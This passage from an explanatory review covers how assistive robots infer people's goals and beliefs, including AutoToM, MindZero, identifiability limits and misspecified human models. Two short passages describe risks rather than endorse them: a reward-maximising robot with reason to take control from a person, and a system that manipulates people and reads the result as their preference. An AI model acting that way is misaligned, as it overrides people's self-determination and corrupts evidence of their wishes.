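$X$ is everything AutoToM has observed. $H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty and is highest when all answers are equally likely. $|M|$ is the number of hidden mental variables, and α sets the penalty for each, so AutoToM adds a variable only if it reduces the uncertainty enough. Here the entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, so the utility is −0.733. This is below the required −0.693, so AutoToM adds Kavya's goal and her action. These help because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet probably wouldn't use roses she thought were damaged. In a story with several steps, AutoToM can also consider earlier steps if extra variables don't reduce the uncertainty enough.

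With GPT-4o, AutoToM scored 75.5% on MMToM-QA, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o alone. Hand-specified models scored 79.8%, only 4.3 points higher than AutoToM's automatically specified ones.

However, the settings in the florist example are too lenient for a robot. With the same penalty, AutoToM would accept an answer once its probability reached about 0.65, whereas the kitchen robot needed 0.9 before helping without asking. The utility also measures certainty, not correctness, so a confident mistake by the language model can end the search early. AutoToM also calls the language model many times for each question. In a quiz this only costs more money, but a robot has to update its inference after nearly every action the person takes.

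### Rewarding a good explanation

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2026) moves most of this work into training. It starts with a small language model, which is given a description of a home and what a person has done there so far. In the household version, the model writes ten guesses about the person's overall goal, such as putting two plates and two forks on the kitchen table, and gives each a probability.

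Nobody tells the model what the person's goal really was. Instead, a separate scorer estimates two things for each guess: how likely the person's actions would be if the guess were right, and how plausible the goal was beforehand. The model's reward is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big[P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\; P(m_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a guess and $q_i$ is the probability the model assigns to it. $P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})$ is the likelihood of the actions so far, given the guess and the states of the home, and $P(m_i)$ is the prior. The last term is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several guesses.

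The kitchen example shows what the entropy term does. After one step left, the likelihood is 0.88 for the mug and 0.12 for the plate, and each has a prior of 0.5. The table gives the reward for three answers the model could give:

| Probability the model gives the mug | Reward without the entropy term | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.82 | −1.12 |
| 0.88 | −1.06 | −0.69 |
| 1.00 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

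The entropy term changes the answer that earns the highest reward from complete certainty to a probability of 0.88, exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. The two match for any set of guesses, so a model that maximises the reward learns to output the probabilities that explicit inference would calculate from the scorer's numbers.

The prior keeps a goal from scoring well just because it fits almost anything the person does. For example, the model might propose that the person wants to move every object in the house. The scorer gives that goal a low prior, as it would for putting an apple in the dishwasher.

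During training, the model makes 32 attempts at the same situation. A standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future and the others less likely. Training the household helper took only 20 simulated episodes, which contained 968 moments to learn from.

The scorer can be a planner, as in the experiments on a small grid. In the household experiments, it was another language model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-235B. The household version of MindZero therefore learned to approximate Bayes' rule from a language model's estimates of how people act rather than from simulated plans.

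### How much time it saves

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero on Online Watch-And-Help, where the helper has to infer the person's goal while the person works. NOPA's planner chose every helper's actions, so the helpers differed only in how they inferred the goal. The large models had to answer without first reasoning at length, because a helper has to decide in real time.

| How the helper inferred the goal | Speed-up |
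|---|---|
| Random guess | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before MindZero training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |
| MindZero without the prior | 17.0% |
| MindZero with a single guess | 10.3% |
| MindZero without the entropy term | 5.2% |

MindZero, a 4-billion-parameter model trained entirely on scores from Qwen3-235B, gave a larger speed-up than Qwen3-235B did when inferring goals itself. Qwen3-235B apparently contains enough information about how people behave in kitchens, but it uses that information better when it scores one guess at a time. BIP-ALM also benefited from using a language model to score individual guesses.

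The entropy term matters more than any other part the team removed. A helper that becomes certain too early fetches the wrong things and then has to put them back.

The lead over Gemini-3-Flash is only 1.4 percentage points on a test of 16 episodes, so it could easily be chance. The main text describes the training and test apartments as different, but the appendix lists one apartment in both sets. The method also worked poorly with Llama-3.2-3B as the starting model, reaching only 4.3%. That model couldn't write its guesses in the required format, so the team first trained it on another model's answers, and it seems to have learned their poor quality as well as their format.

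In the grid task, where a person wants to bring two coloured blocks together, MindZero gave speed-ups of 23.0% and 24.5%, depending on the starting model, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave none. Those two models' guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block. But only MindZero's instructions included the hint that the person always fetches the nearer block first, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of training.

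Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then did four household tasks by controlling a character in a simulated home. Untrained Qwen3-4B sped them up by 2.6%, MindZero by 19.7% and Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4%. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = 0.24), but a study this small would probably miss a difference of four percentage points. Gemini-3-Flash sped people up more than MindZero did in three of the four tasks. The untrained model slowed people down in two tasks, while MindZero sped them up in all four.

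This is good evidence that MindZero's training carries over from simulated people to real ones, at least while they are working on a simulated task. It doesn't show whether the real people liked the help. The speed-up is measured in simulator steps, so it doesn't include any time a person might spend waiting for the robot to compute. The team measured inference in calculations instead of seconds. In its question-answering test, AutoToM needed about five times as many calculations as MindZero with the same 3-billion-parameter model, and ThoughtTracing needed more than 50 times as many.

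### Training with the right answers

When designers have the right answers, they can reward a model for giving them. In their AAAI paper *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered questions about 30-second videos from head-mounted cameras, such as what the wearer wanted, believed or would do next.

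The team worried that the model would guess from single frames, for example by assuming anyone near a sink is washing up. To discourage this, they showed the model each video twice during training, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. A correct answer earned a bonus if the model did well enough on the ordered version compared with the shuffled one.

After training on 872 questions, the model answered 84.7% of 150 new ones correctly, compared with 54.7% before training and 83.3% for people. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the shuffled videos reached 82.7%, or three fewer correct answers. The rule for the bonus was also rather loose. Under the team's main settings, a model would still earn it despite doing better on shuffled videos (60% correct) than on ordered ones (50%).

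On questions from a different collection of videos, the trained model scored 57.5% and the untrained one 51.7%. Training therefore added only about six percentage points on unfamiliar material, compared with 30 on familiar material. Such a drop is the main risk of amortised inference, and a high score on new questions from the same collection can hide it. A household robot would face yet another kind of video, because it usually sees people from across the room, not from a camera on their heads.

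### Are explicit models still necessary?

One reading of these results is that explicit models of the mind remain necessary because language models still reason about people better with them. Zhang and colleagues ran newer language models on MMToM-QA alone and inside AutoToM:

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% |
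| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% |

AutoToM improved all four by 11 to 17 percentage points, and its 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash was the highest score in the study. But GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without AutoToM when it reasoned before answering, only three points below its score with AutoToM. Some of the explicit model's benefit may come from careful step-by-step comparison, which newer language models increasingly do without it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash are no longer their makers' newest models, so these results don't show how much, if at all, current models would benefit from AutoToM.

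On the other reading, explicit models now serve mainly as a training signal. MindZero raised Llama-3.2-3B from 34.8% to 77.8%, close to the best AutoToM result, with a small fraction of the compute. Tianmin Shu, who worked on MMToM-QA, AutoToM and MindZero, calls this approach "internalizing explicit mental reasoning" in an abstract for UMass' *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*.

The 77.8% may overstate what the model learned about minds. The practice questions about goals paired an object the person had already seen with one they hadn't. In several of MMToM-QA's question types, the right answer is the unseen object, because the person would already have taken the other one if they wanted it. A model could do well by learning to choose the unseen object. The speed-ups are better evidence because the helper had to come up with the goals itself.

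For familiar household tasks, the second reading seems more accurate. A small trained network helped people about as much as a far more capable general model, and it can run on a local computer. But Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM and ThoughtTracing out of the assistance tests because they were too slow, and they didn't report a result for NOPA's own goal inference. So the study doesn't show whether MindZero infers goals better than a fast explicit method would.

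Training replaces the slow search for explanations in MindZero's household helper, but the robot still does some explicit reasoning about its uncertainty. It updates its guesses over time with the same family of particle methods as Sequential Inverse Plan Search, and uses NOPA's planner to weigh them and choose how to help.

Explicit inference should also keep an advantage when something changes that the training didn't cover. If a therapist measures that someone can no longer reach above shoulder height, designers can enter that limit into a planner, which will immediately interpret the person's next movement differently. A trained network could use the same information only if it had learned how such a limit affects people's behaviour. A robot could use the fast network for most decisions and save the slow calculation for unusual situations or actions it can't undo. For example, it could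 spend an extra minute on the calculation before throwing away a paper that might be an unread letter.

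## When does inference from behaviour mislead?

The most general problem is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a person wants, so a robot must also rely on assumptions about that person. Its designers can misjudge how reliably the person acts, or leave the person's real goal off the list of goals the robot considers. If the assumptions are wrong, calculating for an extra minute before throwing away a letter only makes the robot's wrong answer more precise. Even when the robot infers a goal correctly, it can end up helping with something the person would rather not be doing.

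### Wanting the mug or failing to avoid it

The person in the narrow kitchen takes four steps to the left and picks up the mug. The obvious explanation is that they wanted it. But they would have moved in the same way if they had wanted to avoid the mug and were very bad at getting what they want. In the Boltzmann model, this means reversing the sign of every value and also the sign of β. The two minus signs cancel,

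$$\exp\big((-\beta)(-Q)\big) = \exp(\beta Q)$$

so the first step left has a probability of 0.88 under either explanation. Further steps will never separate the two.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a general version of this. It describes a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the person's behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the same behaviour.

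This is worse than not knowing how much somebody dislikes a wet floor, which a robot can learn more about by watching them in varied circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, what an observer learns will carry over to new ones even if the reward function remains partly unknown. But varied circumstances help only if the observer knows how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching. Whatever the robot does to help, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

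One response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Such a program can also produce the behaviour, by applying one to the other, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum, because each needs only the behaviour and a line or two more:

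| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants nothing | Zero for everything | Produces this behaviour whatever the reward |
| The person wants only to make these exact movements | 1 for each movement they make, 0 for any other | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| The person hates every movement they make | −1 for each movement they make, 0 for any other | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

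A sensible explanation also has to include which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. The behaviour doesn't show this, so the program will probably be longer. This claim about length is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by noting that people have many biases, which vary greatly. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the person wants to avoid the mug, because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens the program.

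Their poker example is less absurd. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. She stays in the hand. She may want Bob's money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. Exactly opposite goals would thus lead to the same action. We could watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but we could learn from it only by assuming that she then plays to get what she wants.

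### Assumptions that restore an answer

People infer one another's goals all day and often agree, so the task must be possible despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. Inverse planning makes several: that β is positive, that people prefer less effort, and that they want things like mugs and plates. These rule out the possibility that the person is trying to avoid the mug, so the kitchen calculation works again.

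Inference can mislead because the robot relies on its designers' view of what counts as a mistake, and behaviour can't show that this view is wrong. Somebody who takes the long way to the mug may be confused, or may be walking further on a physiotherapist's advice. People's assumptions also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

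Designers could instead use practice runs with a known goal, like those suggested for the joystick, to learn how a particular person plans. This assumes that people pursue a goal they are given in the same way as one of their own. A 2019 study that tried to learn how people plan and what they want in two separate steps also found significant practical challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

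*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a narrower case of the same ambiguity when people interact with AI systems. A biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased one whose environment has a different scale of rewards, so the two can't be told apart by passive observation. A home robot that infers someone keeps choosing the wrong cupboard should at least consider that it has misjudged how much the person values each cupboard.

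### A tremor and an overconfident robot

Even when the type of model is right, its numbers may not suit the person. Consider someone whose tremor makes their first steps unreliable, so that their true β is 0.5. They want the mug on the left, but they step right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.27$$

A robot designed for steadier people assumes β = 3, so one step to the right multiplies the odds that the person wants the plate by $e^{6}$, or about 403. The robot then assigns the plate a probability of 0.998, compared with only 0.73 under the correct β.

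In the earlier decision about whether to help, a robot this confident would fetch the plate without asking, expecting to save nearly four steps. But this person's first step is misleading one time in four, so acting on it saves only 1.3 steps on average, while asking would have saved 3. The robot's estimate can also reverse suddenly. If the person corrects themselves with two steps left, the robot goes from 99.8% sure they want the plate to 99.8% sure they want the mug, and may turn round with the plate in its gripper.

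The robot can do better by treating β as unknown. Suppose it thinks 0.5 and 3 are equally likely. After one step right, it gives the plate a probability of 0.86, which is below the 0.9 it needs before helping without asking, so it asks. If the person then steps back to the left, the two goals are equally likely again. But someone with β = 3 would almost never take one step each way, so the probability that β is 0.5 rises to 0.99. From then on, the robot will be properly cautious about inferring a goal from this person's steps.

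No value of β will fix a model that is wrong about how the person errs. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that knew a simulated person's type of irrationality with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a large one. The Boltzmann robot concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one. Similarly, a household robot could decide that somebody likes crackers almost as much as soup, when they hadn't thought far enough ahead to make soup.

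The robot can also be wrong about what else the person could have done, as it was when its map lacked the wall. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), in the extreme case the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had. The robot then updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias in the model of human behaviour, if designed by an adversary, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the inference error grows at most in proportion to the model's error, so designers can count on a better model to give better inferences. This result is probably the best general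 defence of inverse planning with imperfect models, though designers would still have to check that the assumptions hold for somebody whose movements have changed after a stroke.

That person may also be relearning how to move, so their β this month is out of date by the next. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what somebody wants while they are still learning to get it. They prove that some methods work when the learner improves in certain ways, and that in other cases no method can be guaranteed to work. *GRAIL* (2026) instead learns to recognise goals from demonstrations, including systematically biased ones. In one test, the simulated agent prefers one route to each goal, such as north and then east, over others that are just as short. A Boltzmann model gives equally short routes the same probability, so it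 can't use that habit as evidence of the goal. A system trained on one person's movements could, but somebody would have to record that person pursuing each goal.

### Confidence that falls when nothing fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give β another interpretation. A low β need not mean that the person is irrational. It can mean that the robot's model doesn't explain what they are doing, perhaps because they are avoiding something the robot hasn't detected. Their robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these with every movement:

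$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(a_t \mid s_t;\, \beta, g)\; b_t(\beta)$$

Between updates, the robot evens out the probabilities slightly so that older movements count less. When low values of β become likely, it predicts that the person could go almost anywhere and leaves them more room.

The team recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a small simulated drone crossed the same space. In one setting, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, and a drone that inferred β did about as well as two drones with β fixed at 0.05 and 10. In another, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both others came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination not on the drone's list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β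 was several seconds faster.

The two fixed values are close to no confidence and complete confidence, so a moderate fixed value might have narrowed the gap. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone. A drone that loses confidence can keep away from people, but an assistive robot can't help them that way.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to a robotic arm that learns a person's preferences. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a laptop, from a shelf to a table. The robot considered 19 ways of weighing efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right preference with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When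 they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a preference the robot could not represent, it spread its probability over all the preferences it considered and gave each a low β.

In a further study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. Some corrections concerned a feature that the robot's model included, and others concerned one it lacked. When the feature was missing, a robot that estimated β got significantly closer to the right behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the feature was included, there was no significant difference. People also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted. This seems right, because estimating β stops a robot from drawing the wrong conclusion from a push but doesn't teach it what the person meant. The participants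 were aged 18 to 30 and most had a technical background, so the study doesn't show how the method would handle weak or shaky pushes.

When the robot's confidence is low, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or dismiss the correction and carry on. They acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the right preference is missing or the Boltzmann model is wrong, so a tremor and a missing preference can look alike. Asking is the safer response for an assistive robot, because one that dismisses corrections in both cases will most often ignore the people who find it physically hardest to give them.

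### A goal that isn't on the list

If the person in the kitchen had been going to shut a window, and that wasn't on the robot's list of goals, the robot would still have been 98% sure after two steps to the left that they wanted the mug. Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two listed goals, so the 98% means only that the mug explains the steps far better than the plate does.

An estimate of β would not have revealed the problem, since every step left is exactly what someone fetching the mug efficiently would do. Bobu and colleagues found the same problem with their robot arm. When people started from a different position, some of those protecting their own bodies happened to keep the cup away from the laptop too. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence,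 because others had gone straight past the laptop.

Designers can add "something else" to the list, with a prior of 0.1 and an equal chance of a step in either direction. The mug and the plate get 0.45 each. With β = 1, the probabilities then change like this:

| What the person does | Mug | Plate | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Two steps left, to shut the window | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
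| Six steps, alternately left and right, while on the phone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The robot rates "something else" as more likely when a person paces about, because pacing fits neither object. When the person goes to the window, "something else" is the true answer, but the robot rates it as less likely. "Something else" predicts no particular movement, so any listed goal in the right direction fits the person's path better. The robot will discover its mistake only when the person reaches the mug and leaves it where it is.

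Having a language model write its own hypotheses, as ThoughtTracing and MindZero do, solves part of this problem because designers no longer have to anticipate every goal. If somebody walks left on a cold morning, the model could easily suggest that they want to shut the window. The probability would then be split between the mug and the window, giving the robot reason to wait or ask.

But the model tends to propose goals that were common in its training data, so it may never propose people's more personal reasons. Someone may go to the window every morning because a late husband used to feed the birds there. If the model divides all its probability among ten guesses that don't include this reason, it can be as confidently wrong as the robot with two. A longer list has a drawback too, as Bobu and colleagues point out, because the more a set of hypotheses can express, the more likely some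 wrong hypothesis is to fit any single demonstration. The robot then needs more varied evidence to discover that none of them is right, but an assistive robot often has to act after observing a few steps.

### Goals a person would not endorse

A robot can correctly infer a person's goals and beliefs and still do harm by acting on what it infers, because knowing someone's goals and beliefs doesn't settle what would be good for them. Suppose a man with dementia gets up at six, puts on a tie and looks for his car keys because he wants to go to the office he retired from ten years ago. A robot that inferred only his goal would bring him the keys. A robot that also inferred his beliefs would recognise his mistake and tell him that he has retired, but this might only upset him, and the robot might have to tell him again the next day.

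A designer might respond by having the robot serve what the person would want if they were thinking clearly. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if somebody doesn't act perfectly in their own interest, a robot that maximises their reward has a reason to take control away from them. Suppose the man's breakfast is worth 6 to him when he makes it, because he burns the toast, and 9 when the robot makes it. The robot will take over every morning. If making breakfast himself is worth another 4 to him, the total becomes 10 and the robot should leave him to it, but it will do so only if the designers included that value in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formal account doesn't yet capture self-determination.

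They also describe the risk that a system can change what people do and then treat the new behaviour as evidence of what those people like. In their example, a system that uses manipulative advertising may conclude from a purchase that the customer really likes the product. Similarly, a robot that leaves biscuits beside someone's chair because they are easy to fetch could conclude from the empty plate that the person loves biscuits.

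Somebody also has to decide when a person's present behaviour should count for less. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, cite a proposal that AI in elderly care should change from a tool to a coach to an advocate as a person's cognitive abilities decline. This is a serious change, because an advocate may have to act against what the person is currently trying to do. A robot cannot reliably decide alone when to make it. The robot would infer decline from behaviour that no longer fits its model, but a tremor, a new hobby or a window missing from the list could also cause that mismatch.

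When a robot assumes that a person's actions are an unreliable guide to their goals, it relies more on its prior beliefs about what they want. Suppose someone who chooses the plate nine mornings out of ten takes two steps towards the mug. With β = 1, the robot gives the mug a probability of 0.86. If it considers the person unreliable and uses β = 0.1, that probability falls to 0.14. At low β, the prior therefore largely determines what the robot infers the person wants, and that prior may come from the person's past habits, a form filled in by a relative, or the manufacturer. If the person has changed their breakfast, the robot will keep overruling their choice for longer than it would for someone it considered more reliable.

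It would be better to make the choice openly. While they are still able to, people can say which of their later wishes a robot may go against and who may change that list. One advantage of the written protocol on the wall in New Hampshire is that everybody in the home can read it. But stating wishes in advance doesn't resolve every conflict. A person who once insisted on healthy meals may now take real pleasure in cake, and it isn't obvious that the earlier wish should take priority. A robot can report such a conflict to a carer, but its posterior doesn't determine which wish to follow.

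### What the robot has to watch

Inferring goals also takes far more observation than following instructions. A robot that waits for a command can leave its camera off until it hears one. A robot that uses inverse planning has to watch what a person does before making any request, and to infer beliefs it needs a record of who was in the room when something moved.

People often dislike being observed at home. In earlier research that Wang and colleagues review, participants were uncomfortable with camera sensors even after being assured that the sensors only detected whether somebody was present and stored no images. Others objected strongly to devices that continuously watch, listen and record, and preferred AI to draw on existing emails, texts or even medical records. People often had no such concern about workplace robots that learned only from interacting with them.

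Running a small model inside the home would keep the video there, but people's discomfort with sensors that stored nothing suggests that this won't satisfy everyone. The robot's inferences can also be more sensitive than the video. An estimate of β that falls over several months is a crude medical record, and a list of the person's false beliefs is a more precise one. Family members or an insurer might want to see these records, which would also include visitors and carers who didn't choose to live with a robot. The therapist's assessment suggested earlier, which the person agrees to share, would provide some of the same information with much less monitoring.

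### Is there a hidden goal to find?

All the remedies so far assume that the person has a goal and that the robot's job is to infer it. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) disputes this assumption as a foundation for robots that deal with people. It credits theory of mind with major advances, but predicts that robots based on it will plateau in the social situations they can handle.

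Jung identifies three assumptions behind most of this work: that meaning originates in hidden mental states and is then expressed in behaviour, that understanding someone requires inference rather than participation, and that a passive observer has everything needed to interpret what people do. The false-belief test fits these assumptions, since the child watches the characters without interacting with them.

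He draws on ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, two traditions that study how people make their actions understandable to one another during an exchange. On this view, a raised hand becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. Similarly, people say "thank you" because it is the fitting response to a kind gesture, and we needn't assume that an inner state of gratitude caused it. In the kitchen example, the step to the left may not express any settled goal. The robot moves towards the mug, the person shakes their head, the robot stops, and together they work out what happens next.

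Jung therefore wants designers to build robots that can start an interaction, keep it going and repair it when something goes wrong. The robot should also treat each action as a hypothesis about the situation and test it by seeing how people respond. He sees signs that this can work without inferring mental states in language models, which produce sensible replies by predicting what plausibly comes next, and in 2016 research on self-driving cars that account for how their movements affect other drivers.

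Defenders of inverse planning can accept much of this, because the method doesn't require a passive observer. In an assistance game the robot learns while it acts, and the Minecraft assistant removed extra blocks after a player corrected it by breaking one or two. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) comes even closer to treating actions as hypotheses. Its robot looks for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, because a person's next action is most informative there. The cars in Jung's example also rely on a reward function for the human driver, which the researchers obtained by inverse reinforcement learning.

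They can also point to cases where coordination comes too late. When Alice walks towards the cabinet that no longer holds her bowl, nothing has yet gone wrong between her and the robot, so there is nothing to repair. The robot can warn her only if it has kept track of what she saw. Predicting the plausible next action wasn't enough in MindHelper's tests either. MindClaw completed no tasks without its table of people's beliefs. Jung reports no experiment of his own, and he acknowledges that the participatory systems he admires are limited to specific tasks such as a lane change or a handover.

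His criticism is strongest when people haven't decided what they want. Somebody who wanders into the kitchen may be a little hungry, a little bored and open to suggestion. An inverse planner will still assign probabilities to goals such as making tea, making toast or going to the window, and a guess of tea may become correct only because the robot put the kettle on. Wang and colleagues reached a related conclusion from design sessions with 26 people who develop AI products. They recommend treating theory of mind as part of a continuous exchange with the user, rather than as a separate module that makes an inference and passes it on.
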